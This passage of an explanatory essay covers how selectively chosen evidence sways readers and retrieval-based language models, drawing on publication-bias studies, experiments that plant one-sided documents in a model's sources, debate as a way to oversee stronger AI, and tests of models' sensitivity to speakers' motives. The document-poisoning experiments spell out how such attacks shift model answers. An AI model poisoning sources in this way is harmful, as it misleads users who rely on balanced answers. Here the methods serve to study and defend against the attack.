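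The counts also show how much to trust a single favourable article. Of the 38 trials the FDA judged positive, 37 were published as positive, as were 11 of the 36 it judged negative or questionable. A positive trial was therefore about 3.2 times as likely as the others to produce a favourable article, and the FDA agreed with 37 of the 48 favourable articles (77%). Such an article is evidence that the trial succeeded, but a reader who knew only the journals would overestimate its strength.

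Turner and colleagues couldn't determine whether sponsors and authors had failed to submit the negative trials or journals had rejected them. A collection can therefore become one-sided even if no one intended it. A retrieval system that searched only journals would find the same 51 trials as the doctor.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported 47% of the negative trials, up from 11% for the older drugs. They had exaggerated the drugs' effect by 0.05 on a standard scale, down from 0.10, and the exaggeration vanished when the analysis included only clearly approved doses. In between, journals had begun to require researchers to register trials in advance, and a 2007 law had made registration compulsory for many trials. Registration lets readers find out which trials exist, and the unravelling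 argument depends on their knowing this. However, lawsuits and bad publicity may also have contributed to the improvement, and four drugs are a small sample.

The sponsor's article on two of the newer trials could mislead readers without inventing anything. Neither trial had found a significant benefit. The article combined them and handled patients who dropped out by a method other than the planned one, which produced a significant result. The abstract reported this result, but the article didn't mention that each trial had failed separately until the fifth page of the results section.

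The size of the problem varies. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* applied the same method to another class of drugs and found that only four of 24 trials were missing from the literature, with no significant exaggeration overall. The review *Reporting bias in medical research* collected examples from 40 medical conditions, which shows that the problem is widespread but not how often it occurs.

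### What one-sided documents do to a model's answers

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, tested whether a model's answers change when someone adds true but one-sided documents to its sources. They used 210 questions on 42 controversial topics, such as whether pharmacies should sell birth control without a prescription. For each topic, they added two to seven short documents arguing for the same side. A language model wrote the documents, so two people checked a sample of 252. They found that the supplied sources supported every checkable claim in the sample and that every document in it was clearly one-sided.

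For each question, the retrieval system gave Claude Opus 4.8 the five most relevant documents, and the model wrote a short answer. A second model labelled each answer +1 if it supported the proposal, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral. The stance score is the average of these labels. It was +0.04 without added documents.

At the highest level, the added documents made up an average of 18.9% of the argumentative documents on each topic, though less than 1% of the whole collection. Supportive documents moved the score to +0.373, meaning that supporting answers outnumbered opposing ones by 37 percentage points, and opposing documents moved it to −0.325. Even at this level, fewer than two of the five documents that reached the model were added ones. The effect grew steadily with the share of added documents. At 6.4%, 11.9% and 14.4%, supportive documents produced scores of +0.115, +0.230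 and +0.297, and opposing documents showed the same pattern.

Four models from other companies also moved in the expected direction at the 18.9% level. With supportive documents, they scored from +0.318 (Gemma 4) to +0.495 (Llama 4 Maverick). With opposing documents, three of them scored between −0.31 and −0.42, but Gemma 4 scored only −0.095.

The instructions probably enlarged these effects. They told the model to use only the retrieved documents, to give a direct answer, and not to say that the documents were insufficient. A careful reader of a one-sided file would want to point out that it was insufficient. The experiment therefore shows how much selection affects the answers when the model can't flag the problem, and a model with less restrictive instructions might do better.

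Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, did allow for some scepticism by including instructions to think critically in their prompt. For each of 452 open-ended questions, they added one, five or ten one-sided passages to the ordinary sources, which were Wikipedia pages. To measure slant, they turned each text into an embedding, found the direction along which texts on the same question differed most, and scored each text by its position along that direction. These scores agreed closely with another language model's ratings (correlation 0.90), but Wu and Saxena didn't compare them with human ratings.

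With ten passages added, at least 97% of the documents reaching the model were one-sided. All three models' answers shifted by 1.2 to 2 times the average slant of their normal answers. GPT-4.1, by far the largest model, shifted less than the others after one added passage, but about as much after five or ten.

Wu and Saxena also ran the passages through an automatic fact-checker. Of the sentences it could judge, it rated 73% to 79% as supported in the one-sided passages and only 63% in the ordinary Wikipedia pages. This suggests that a filter for false documents would let most one-sided ones through. It doesn't establish that the passages were true, because a tool that rejects over a third of the claims it can judge in Wikipedia isn't very reliable. Yang and colleagues' human check is better evidence on that point.

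### Spin in medical abstracts

Selection can also happen inside a single document. Medical researchers call reporting "spin" when it makes a treatment look better than the results justify, for example by drawing attention away from a main result that wasn't statistically significant. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study that found spin in about 60% of the abstracts of trials with nonsignificant main results.

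Yun and colleagues used 30 abstracts of cancer trials in which the treatment had shown no significant benefit on its main measure. An earlier team had rewritten each one without spin, at nearly the same length. One original concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective" as the alternative, and highlighted longer responses among the patients who responded. The rewritten version said A was not more effective. It kept the finding about responses, but added the death rates (35.4% with A and 33.5% without) and a second measure that showed no difference.

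Twenty-two language models rated the treatment's benefit from 0 to 10 after reading each version. On average, their ratings were 3.38 points higher with spin. Human experts' ratings in the earlier study had risen by only 0.71 points, less than those of any model. Some difference between versions is reasonable, because the rewritten abstracts can contain unfavourable facts that the originals left out. But the experts faced the same omissions, so these can't explain why the models' ratings changed so much more.

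Many of the models could recognize spin when asked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97% of the abstracts correctly, compared with an average of 67%. Even the models that spotted spin well were swayed by it more than the experts were when they rated the treatment. The spin also remained when models rewrote the abstracts in plain language for patients. Three models that read only these summaries rated treatments 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract had spin. No human readers rated the summaries, so their effect on patients is unknown.

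Asking a model to look for spin before rating the treatment reduced the average gap from 3.38 to 1.14, which is still above the experts' 0.71. Giving the model its own earlier verdict on whether the abstract contained spin reduced the gap only to 2.59. Both methods did worse on a second set of 150 abstracts from other fields, where giving the model its earlier verdict didn't help at all. However, GPT-4o rather than human experts wrote the versions without spin in that set. All 22 models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may well behave differently.

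### Equal places for each side

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to choose documents by the side they take. A small classifier labels the 20 most relevant documents as supporting, opposing or neutral. The system then gives the model two supporting documents, two opposing ones and one neutral one, and looks further down the ranking if it runs short of any kind. It also adds an instruction saying that the documents may be unbalanced and asking the model to weigh the strongest evidence on each side. These are the stance scores for Claude Opus 4.8 at the 18.9% level:

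| Defence | Supportive documents added | Opposing documents added |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Instruction only | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Quota only | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Quota and instruction | +0.024 | +0.019 |

Most of the improvement came from the quota, which makes sense because an instruction can't supply missing arguments. The quota also added little time, since classifying 20 documents on a graphics processor took about 1.5% as long as writing the answer. When nobody had tampered with the collection, the answers covered more of the arguments and were about as accurate as before.

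The quota also did better than a common method that picks documents with different content. When the added documents were opposing, that method selected slightly fewer of them but left a score of −0.148, because documents can differ in wording and still argue for the same side. When they were supportive, the two methods did not clearly differ.

The classifier sometimes misjudges which side a document supports. In one case, two documents supported electronic voting machines by attacking online voting, and the classifier mistook their hostile tone for opposition to the machines. The model received four supporting documents and no opposing ones, and the number of added documents rose from three to four. At the lowest dose, the improvement could have been due to chance. The score is also an average, so 105 strongly supportive answers and 105 strongly opposed ones could put it near zero.

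BiasDef, a defence proposed by Wu and Saxena, removes groups of passages that are both unusually relevant and unusually slanted. Under attack, it reduced the shift in answers by a factor of six to nine, depending on the model. When there was no attack, however, it lowered the share of relevant documents among the five retrieved from 64% to 56%. By these criteria, passages from an honest advocate who answers the question directly may closely resemble an attacker's.

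Equal places are a sensible default for questions about values, where readers want the best case for each side. On a factual question they can create false balance. Suppose 20 independent inspectors, as accurate as the neutral one in the earlier example, examine a faulty pump. Typically, 18 report a fault and two call the pump sound, which makes a fault practically certain. Under the quota, the system shows two reports from each side. A reader who saw only these four would calculate a ratio of 18²/9.5² ≈ 3.6 and put the probability of a fault at 0.78, and one who just counted them would think the inspectors were evenly split. The system would have misled both readers by selecting which reports they saw, as the seller did with his 20 tests.

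Yang and colleagues used only questions without a generally accepted answer, so their results don't show how often this would happen. A designer could apply the quota only to contested questions, but someone would have to decide which questions those are, and a manufacturer whose product has a proven defect would like people to think the matter is still open. Many questions also depend on both values and facts. One example is whether pharmacies should sell birth control without a prescription, and a quota for the whole question would balance the medical facts as well as the values.

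The quota would not help the pump buyer if the seller supplied the whole file, because there would be no opposing documents to find. The rule fills empty places with the next most relevant documents, so the model would receive the same five passes.

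## Does it help if several documents agree, or if opponents both testify?

A buyer who doesn't want to depend on the seller's file can search the web for other opinions. They may find several pages whose authors all say the pump is sound, or one by a rival dealer who says it is faulty. Either can be good evidence, depending on where the authors got their information and what they stood to gain.

### Five pages, or one page five times?

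Suppose five trade websites review pumps for sale. As an illustration, say each site has a 0.9 probability of publishing a page that calls a particular pump sound if it is sound, and a 0.3 probability if it is faulty. One such page has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.3 = 3 and raises the probability that the pump is sound from 0.5 to 0.75. The model finds such a page on all five sites.

If each author examined the pump independently, the ratios multiply to 3⁵ = 243 and the probability rises to 0.996. But if all five sites reprint the same press release, either all publish or none do. Finding five pages is then as likely as finding one, so the ratio is still 3 and the probability is 0.75.

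A reader who thinks the two explanations equally likely has to average the chances of seeing five pages under each of them:

(0.9⁵ + 0.9) / (0.3⁵ + 0.3) ≈ 4.9

This gives a probability of 0.83, only a third of the way from 0.75 to 0.996. It is this low because five independent authors would all praise a faulty pump only about twice in a thousand cases, while a single press release would praise it three times in ten. So if the pump is faulty and all five pages praise it, they almost certainly came from a press release. Even a reader who gives the press release only a 10% chance must cut the ratio from 243 to 19.

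| Sites, all favourable | Ratio if independent | Ratio if one source | Ratio if either is equally likely | Probability sound in the last case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 4.4 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 243 | 3 | 4.9 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 3 | 4.2 | 0.81 |
| 20 | about 3.5 billion | 3 | 3.4 | 0.77 |

After the first few sites, further agreement makes the evidence slightly weaker. Independent authors sometimes disagree even about a sound pump, and 20 of them would all praise one only 12% of the time. Unanimity therefore makes it more likely that the apparently separate documents derive from a common source. If five out of five pages are favourable, the probability of a common source rises from 0.50 to 0.67, and if 20 out of 20 are, it rises to 0.91.

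Counting the documents that agree treats them all as independent. A system that takes a vote across its documents does the same, so anyone who can publish the same claim several times can exploit it.

### Signs of a common source

Shared errors are the strongest sign of copying. Accurate authors will agree on the pump's true shaft speed whether or not they have read each other's work, so that agreement is only weak evidence of copying. But suppose two pages give the same wrong serial number, and a careful author makes that particular mistake once in 100 times. Two independent authors would both make it once in 10,000 times, whereas an author and a copyist would share it once in 100, so the shared error is 100 times as likely if one page was copied from the other.

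A long sentence that appears word for word on two sites is also good evidence of copying, though a stock phrase such as "within limits" is not. Different wording is weaker evidence of independence than it used to be, because a language model can rewrite one press release in five styles within seconds. Five pages that appear within hours of a press release probably depend on it, while a page from the month before can't have copied it. The five sites may also have the same owner. A retrieval system that passes on only the text of each page removes the dates and the ownership, the two signs that rewriting doesn't hide.

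Sources can also be only partly independent. Two reviewers may test the pump on different days and write different reports, but if the seller lent both of them the same faulty pressure gauge, they will make the same mistake.

Authors can also be independent of each other and still share an interest. Suppose five co-owners inspect the pump separately, and each, like the seller in the earlier example, calls 98% of sound pumps and 90% of faulty ones sound. If all five call it sound, their joint ratio is only 1.09⁵ ≈ 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.60 that it is sound. It would take 27 such owners to match one neutral inspector.

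If each witness would say the same thing whatever the truth, each likelihood ratio is 1, and multiplying any number of them still gives 1. Roche, in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, describes this as a general result: agreement doesn't make a claim more probable unless the witnesses have some individual credibility. *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) identifies an exception for independent testimonies that also agree on incidental details. If two people who have never met both mention the same hairline crack under a pump's baseplate, they have probably both looked at the pump. On the web, however, such a match could equally mean that one copied the other.

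### When agreement should raise trust in the witnesses

Readers usually have to judge the witnesses' reliability and the pump's condition at the same time. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann modeled this problem. In a simple version of their model, a witness is either reliable and always reports the truth, or unreliable and says "sound" half the time regardless of the pump's condition. Suppose the reader initially gives each witness a 50% chance of being reliable, and only 10% of pumps this old are sound. Independent witnesses then call the pump sound, one after another.

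| Witnesses who have said "sound" | Probability the pump is sound | Probability the first witness is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.64 |

The first report makes the reader more confident that the pump is sound but much less confident in the witness, because most people who call such an old pump sound are guessing. Further reports make the claim more believable, and the first witness regains credibility as a result. Madsen, a psychologist, describes this fall and recovery in trust as U-shaped and has compared it with how people revise their trust. In one test of the model, participants lowered their trust after a surprising report and raised it again as others agreed. They lowered it once more when they learned that the sources had all been taught the same school of thought.

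Additional witnesses again help only if they are independent. If the second to fifth witnesses merely repeat the first, the reader should keep using the second row of the table, which gives a probability of 0.25 for the pump and 0.17 for the witness.

A surprising report can also end up more credible than an ordinary one when independent sources agree. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, call this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. Suppose two independent technicians each have a 50% chance of being reliable and otherwise guess. If exactly one of a pump's two bearings is worn, one technician's report is right with probability 0.75, and the probability rises to 0.90 if both name the same bearing. If exactly one of 100 seals in a large installation is leaking, one technician's report that it is seal 37 is right with probability only 0.505. But two guessers would hardly ever pick the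 same seal, so the probability rises to 0.99 if the second technician also names seal 37.

Naming seal 37 also doesn't count against the first technician. McGrew (2025) points out in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* that a witness isn't less credible for making a claim that is improbable only because it is specific, such as a report of the winning number in a fair lottery. The praise for the old pump did count against its source, because unreliable witnesses give such praise far more often than it is true.

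### When opponents both testify

Two authors with the same interest may agree because it suits them both. Two authors with opposite interests each have a reason to expose what the other leaves out, which is partly why trials are adversarial. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines whether such competition brings out all the relevant facts when the parties provide verifiable information.

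The earlier example of 20 pressure tests shows how this can work. Suppose a rival dealer, who wants the buyer to choose a different pump, has the same 20 reports as the seller, and neither can forge any. The buyer is naive, so he takes every report at face value and never asks why someone sent it.

If the pump is faulty and passed ten of the 20 tests, the seller sends the ten passes. The naive buyer, seeing only these, would put the odds at 357 to 1 that the pump is sound. But the rival sends the ten failures, and the 20 results together strongly suggest that the pump is faulty. If the pump is sound, the seller's 18 passes easily outweigh the rival's two failures. In both cases the buyer sees every result and so reaches the right answer without thinking about anyone's motives.

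In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) summarise the argument that everything comes out in equilibrium if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) applies this argument to a reader who chooses between two actions. Whenever one action is better for the reader, the party who favours it can settle the matter with exact proof. Adding an opponent therefore never leaves the reader worse off when the evidence is verifiable.

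Milgrom and Roberts conclude that whether competition reveals the truth depends on the reader and the parties' interests. A reader who knows the parties' preferences and what evidence could exist may not need competition, because she can infer that whatever a party leaves out would hurt its case. For an unsophisticated or poorly informed reader, competition generally isn't enough. It can make up for that reader's lack of knowledge and scepticism if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the reader is trying to advance the parties' welfare, as an arbitrator might. In other settings, the reader needs both competition and scepticism.

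### How competition fails

Rivals sometimes have interests in common. If two dealers competing for a sale both stock pumps of the same design, neither wants to mention a fault in it. Gentzkow and Kamenica also describe how silence can persist when parties speak in turn. Each withholds something it would like the reader to know, because revealing it would provoke others into revealing something worse.

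Competition can even reduce disclosure. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's example, two drug companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Each company can run a test that shows which patients its own drug helps, or reveal nothing. Half of the patients always buy the drug that looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well. These are the shares of patients who buy from each company:

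| | Company B reveals nothing | Company B reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company A reveals nothing | A 25%, B 25% | A 40%, B 20% |
| Company A reveals | A 20%, B 40% | A 34%, B 34% |

Whatever B does, A sells more by revealing nothing, and the same is true for B. Patients therefore learn nothing, although both companies would sell more if both revealed. A single owner of the two drugs would have disclosed everything. The problem disappears if each company can also test its competitor's drug, because each would publish the other's failures. In the pump example, competition worked because the rival held the seller's test reports. A rival who could document only his own pumps could not have provided evidence about the seller's.

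Disclosure can also cost money. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that a reader can then be worse off with more parties, because each has less reason to disclose if it expects others to. Disclosure can harm a party in other ways too. In one example from *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026), a company that reveals a drink's ingredients to consumers also reveals its recipe to competitors.

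Unequal resources also matter when the reader has limited space. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that nobody can drown out an opponent with useless messages, which is reasonable for a reader who can process everything but less so for a model with room for only five pages in its context. If the seller publishes 50 pages, his opponent publishes one, and the system picks five of the 51 at random, the opponent's page has less than a 10% chance of reaching the model.

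Claims that the reader can't verify cause a more basic problem. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) studies opposed parties who can misreport the facts at a reasonable cost, such as election candidates and newspapers with opposite politics. Suppose the rival dealer is a mirror image of the seller, so he calls 98% of faulty pumps and 90% of sound ones faulty. If the seller writes "sound" and the rival writes "faulty", the joint ratio is (0.98/0.90) × (0.90/0.98) = 1, so the buyer learns nothing about the pump from the two reports.

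Agreement between these two opponents would be much more informative. If the rival also calls the pump sound, he is speaking against his own interest, and the likelihood ratio for his statement is 0.10/0.02 = 5. Together with the seller's praise, this raises the probability that the pump is sound to 0.84. When documents come from opposing sides, a reader can therefore often learn most from the points that both sides concede.

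Sometimes the party who would be harmed has written none of the documents. If a pump has a leaking seal, and the seller, the manufacturer and the broker all gain from its sale, the person with the strongest reason to reveal the leak may be the operator who will stand next to the pump next year. He doesn't yet know the pump exists and has no records of it. A search would return documents from three separate organisations, none of which wants the fault known.

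### Debates between language models

AI researchers have tested a controlled form of competition called debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which answer is right.

The best-known experiment, reported by Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, is now mainly of historical interest because its models are several generations old. It used difficult comprehension questions about science fiction stories. For each question, two debaters had the full story, and one was assigned the correct answer and the other a plausible wrong one. The judge saw only the question, the two answers and the debate, which ran for three rounds with a limit of 150 words per debater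 in each.

Debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. For comparison, the researchers also tested "consultancy", in which a single model argued for one answer while the judge asked questions. The consultant's answer was wrong half of the time.

| Judge, without access to the story | No help | One consultant | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
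| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

A model judge that could read the story scored about 93%, so debate recovered much of the accuracy the judges lost by not seeing it. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the side with the correct answer more. But the judges became less accurate as consultants grew more persuasive, because the consultants improved more at defending wrong answers than correct ones.

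Much of the benefit came from the quotations. Model judges did worse when debaters could only argue, because the debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. They did best when debaters could only quote. Khan and colleagues caution that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right. Even with the verification tool, model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations that they had been instructed not to trust.

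Later results are mixed, especially when the judge can see the same material as the debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that a 2025 comparison of four oversight games found debate did best for a given gap in ability, but success declined in all four as the supervised model became stronger. Elasky and colleagues ran their own tests on programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, a critic chose whether to agree or disagree, and a weaker judge with access to the problem ruled on the solution.

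Adding the critic improved the judges' scores by about 14 to 16 points over consultancy in three of five pairs of models, mostly because the judges approved fewer wrong solutions. It made no significant difference in the other two pairs. The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked what it said. In the two pairs where it didn't help, judges checked much less with a critic present and treated its disagreement as testimony to summarise. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique provided most of the benefit.

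In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can correct beliefs that judges already hold. Their experiments included 507 people and covered little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the judges started from a false general belief. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which had no hidden text but knew more about the topics than the judges did. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a real improvement but not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Consultancy produced no improvement. Carro and colleagues also conclude that the benefit carried over to related questions, but accuracy there rose only from 50.6% to 58.4%, a change that was not statistically significant.

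Results varied between model judges. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could have been due to chance. Using several model judges didn't significantly improve accuracy, even as their number grew. In panels of similar models, minorities that started out right switched to the wrong answer more often than minorities that started out wrong switched to the right one, while the reverse was true in diverse panels. This is probably the common-source problem again, since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

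### Documents written before anyone asked the question

Verifying a quotation proves less when an interested party wrote the document. In the tests with stories, the story settled the question, so a genuine quotation was evidence about the right answer. A program that checked quotations against the seller's file would confirm that the report contains the words "within limits", but not that anyone measured the vibration. To settle the question as the story did, a record would have to come from someone neither side controls, such as an independent laboratory.

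The experimenters also guaranteed that both sides took part with the same evidence and word limit, and that one side was right. Nobody guarantees this on the web. A model that has only the seller's file is closer to a judge with one consultant, and in that setup more persuasive writing led to worse answers.

Documents written separately may not address each other. Elasky and colleagues' finding that one critique is enough suggests that a long exchange isn't necessary, but their critic had read the specific solution it was criticising. A rival's brochure about his own pumps doesn't address the seller's vibration reading. Opposing legal briefs resemble the experiments more closely, since the second brief usually answers the first point by point and both cite a record that the court can check.

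A designer could instead prompt a second model to argue against the seller's file. That model might detect a gap in the report numbers, or two readings a year apart that are identical to the last digit. But it doesn't have the missing reports, so it couldn't do what the rival dealer did in the earlier example.

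## Do language models discount what interested parties write?

A reader who knows that the seller wrote the inspection report should raise the probability that the pump is sound only from 0.50 to about 0.52. In experiments, some language models have adjusted in this way when a short text stated who was speaking and what they stood to gain. They did much worse with real advertisements. When nothing in the text prompts them to consider motive, models usually accept what they read.

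### When a document contradicts the model's memory

Researchers first studied the simpler question of whether a model follows a document that contradicts what it learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) calls such a contradiction a context-memory conflict, as opposed to an inter-context conflict, in which two documents contradict each other.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) describes two early results that seemed to conflict. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct name in passages with a wrong one, and models kept to their trained answer about 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues gave models fluently written passages that supported a wrong answer, and the models followed them about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the writing, because swapping a name leaves a passage slightly incoherent. The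 later study also used newer models, which may explain part of the difference.

Jeripity Venkata then tested five more recent models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each question followed a sentence that gave a wrong answer, such as the wrong director for a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the wrong answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Models did so less often if they had already answered the question from memory earlier in the conversation. Claude then switched to the wrong answer 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. Claude switched for 95% of the least-known subjects and 72% of the best-known ones.

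*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) found that documents were less persuasive to models about facts that change over time or are in dispute. Whether a fact was of this kind predicted a model's resistance better than the popularity of its subject did. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect, perhaps because the facts tested, such as who directed a film, don't change.

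The instructions had the largest effect on whether the models followed the document. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models either to use only the document, or to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. All five followed the document when told to use only that. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6% of the time, Claude 8% and Gemini 12%, but Llama 4 Maverick still followed it 51% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71%.

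These figures probably overstate how readily the models accept false statements. Without a document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so they often had no correct answer to override. The false sentence also had no named author and came in the user's own message. A person told who directed an obscure film and then asked who directed it might well repeat the name.

A model has learned no answer in training that it could compare with the seller's report on one particular pump, so any reason to doubt the report has to come from what the model can infer about its author.

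### What a rational reader would do

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested whether models adjust their belief in a statement according to its author's intentions and incentives. They call this ability motivational vigilance. It is separate from judging whether the author is competent. They measured the models against a mathematical description of a rational listener that Oktar and colleagues had developed for studies of people.

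The benchmark begins with the speaker, who cares partly about the listener and partly about himself:

R = λR<sub>L</sub> + (1 − λ)R<sub>S</sub>

R<sub>L</sub> is what the listener gains from an action, R<sub>S</sub> is what the speaker gains from it, and λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). The speaker assumes the listener will believe and act on whatever he says. The higher R is for the action a statement would lead to, the more likely he is to make that statement.

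A vigilant listener reasons backwards from this. She asks how likely the speaker would have been to recommend the product if it were good, and how likely if it were bad. The ratio of these two probabilities is the likelihood ratio used earlier for the pump, but the listener now derives it from the speaker's motives instead of assuming it.

Suppose buying a sound pump is worth +1 to the buyer, buying a faulty one is worth −1, and not buying is worth 0. The seller earns a commission s on a sale and nothing otherwise. He expects the buyer to buy if he writes "sound" and to walk away if he writes "faulty". Writing "sound" then gives R = λ + (1 − λ)s for a sound pump and R = −λ + (1 − λ)s for a faulty one, while writing "faulty" always gives 0. In the benchmark, the probability that he writes "sound" is

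P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−βR</sup>)

where β measures how consistently he chooses the option with the higher reward. Let β = 3, λ = 0.5 and s = 1. For a sound pump, R is 1 and he writes "sound" 95% of the time. For a faulty pump, his concern for the buyer exactly cancels his commission, so R is 0 and he writes "sound" half the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, which raises the probability that the pump is sound from 0.5 to 0.66.

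The table shows the probability after "sound" for other sellers:

| Seller's benevolence λ | No commission (s = 0) | Commission s = 1 | Commission s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

The mostly selfish seller on an ordinary commission is about as uninformative as the seller in the earlier example. Tripling the commission makes even a fairly considerate seller nearly uninformative. The mostly selfish seller isn't very informative without a commission either, because he then has little reason to prefer one word to the other. In this example the buyer knows λ and s. In the full benchmark, the listener is unsure of them and averages over their possible values.

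### Advice, secrets and sixteen speakers

In their first experiment, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet play a two-player game. Each player sees pictures of blue and yellow circles and has to give the difference between the number of blue circles and the number of yellow ones. Player 1 gets easy pictures, and Player 2 gets hard ones with the same answers. Player 2 makes a first guess, then sees either a number that Player 1 chose to send as advice or, in secret, the answer that Player 1 actually gave, and can revise the guess. Player 1 can use advice to mislead a rival, but has no reason to falsify an answer that nobody else is supposed to see.

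Both models moved their guesses less after advice than after a secretly observed answer. They also moved further when the two players shared rewards than when they competed. People showed the same pattern in an earlier study, though the difference was small. On average, they moved 34% of the way towards advice and 37% towards a secret answer. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, they moved further in every condition, and by more than 60% in three cases out of four. Reasoning therefore made them trust both advice and secret answers more.

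The second experiment tested ten models against the benchmark. In scenarios about finance, real estate and medicine, a speaker recommended a product. Wu and colleagues created 16 speakers by combining four characters, who differed in how close they were to the listener, with four incentives. Each model rated the product after each recommendation and, in separate conversations, rated how trustworthy each character was and how much each incentive was worth to the speaker. Wu and colleagues used the trust and incentive ratings in the benchmark to predict how the model should have rated the products, then correlated these predictions with the model's actual ratings.

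| Model | Correlation with the benchmark | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.911 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.876 | 0.922 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.845 | 0.941 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.788 | 0.925 |
| o3-mini | 0.716 | 0.712 |
| o1 | 0.705 | 0.861 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.608 | 0.701 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.349 | 0.550 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.326 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.288 | 0.266 |

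The large models without built-in reasoning did best, and the small ones did poorly. The three reasoning models (o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1) also did worse than the large ones, especially when advising a user. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.793 when it received the recommendation itself and −0.141 when it was helping a user decide. A model is in the advising role when a pump buyer asks it about the seller's report.

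A high correlation with the benchmark doesn't show that a model judges motives correctly, because the benchmark uses the model's own ratings of trust and incentives. A model that wrongly trusted a swindler and then believed him would still be consistent with the benchmark. The scenarios were invented and had no true answer, so the experiment couldn't measure accuracy. Correlation also doesn't measure the size of the adjustment. If a model lowered its ratings by 10 points wherever the benchmark was 20 points lower, and by 20 wherever it was 40 lower, the correlation would still be 1. The comparison with people doesn't depend on the model's own ratings, though people can be wrong about motives too.

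The format may also have helped. The model rated all 16 speakers in one conversation, and only the speaker and the incentive changed between ratings, which made it fairly obvious that these were what mattered.

### Three hundred advertisements

Real sales talk is messier, so Wu and colleagues took 300 randomly chosen sponsored segments from YouTube videos. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B rated the quality of the advertised product, how much the channel gained from the deal, and how much viewers could trust the channel. Wu and colleagues removed brand names from the transcripts to keep the models from relying on training data about the products.

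Correlations with the benchmark fell to between −0.01 and 0.19, depending on the model and the prompt. Wu and colleagues then added a one-sentence instruction to consider the channel's intentions and incentives in recommending the product. This raised the correlation in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, and the increase was statistically significant in eight. The highest value was 0.31, still far below the same models' results with the invented speakers.

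Length seems to be part of the problem. Even with the reminder, correlations with the benchmark were higher for the shortest quarter of the transcripts than for the longest in 10 of 12 comparisons, and practically zero for both quarters in the other two. For example, when GPT-4o answered directly and for itself, the correlation was 0.39 for the shortest quarter and zero for the longest. Each quarter contained only about 75 advertisements, so the individual figures are rough.

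The low correlations don't necessarily mean that the models accepted the advertisements' claims. Every channel had a sponsor, so incentives may have varied less than they did among the invented speakers, and a narrow range lowers a correlation by itself. Wu and colleagues also suggest that the models' ratings may have reflected how knowledgeable the speaker was, which the benchmark leaves out. A model that was sceptical of every advertisement and rated every product five out of ten would also show no correlation.

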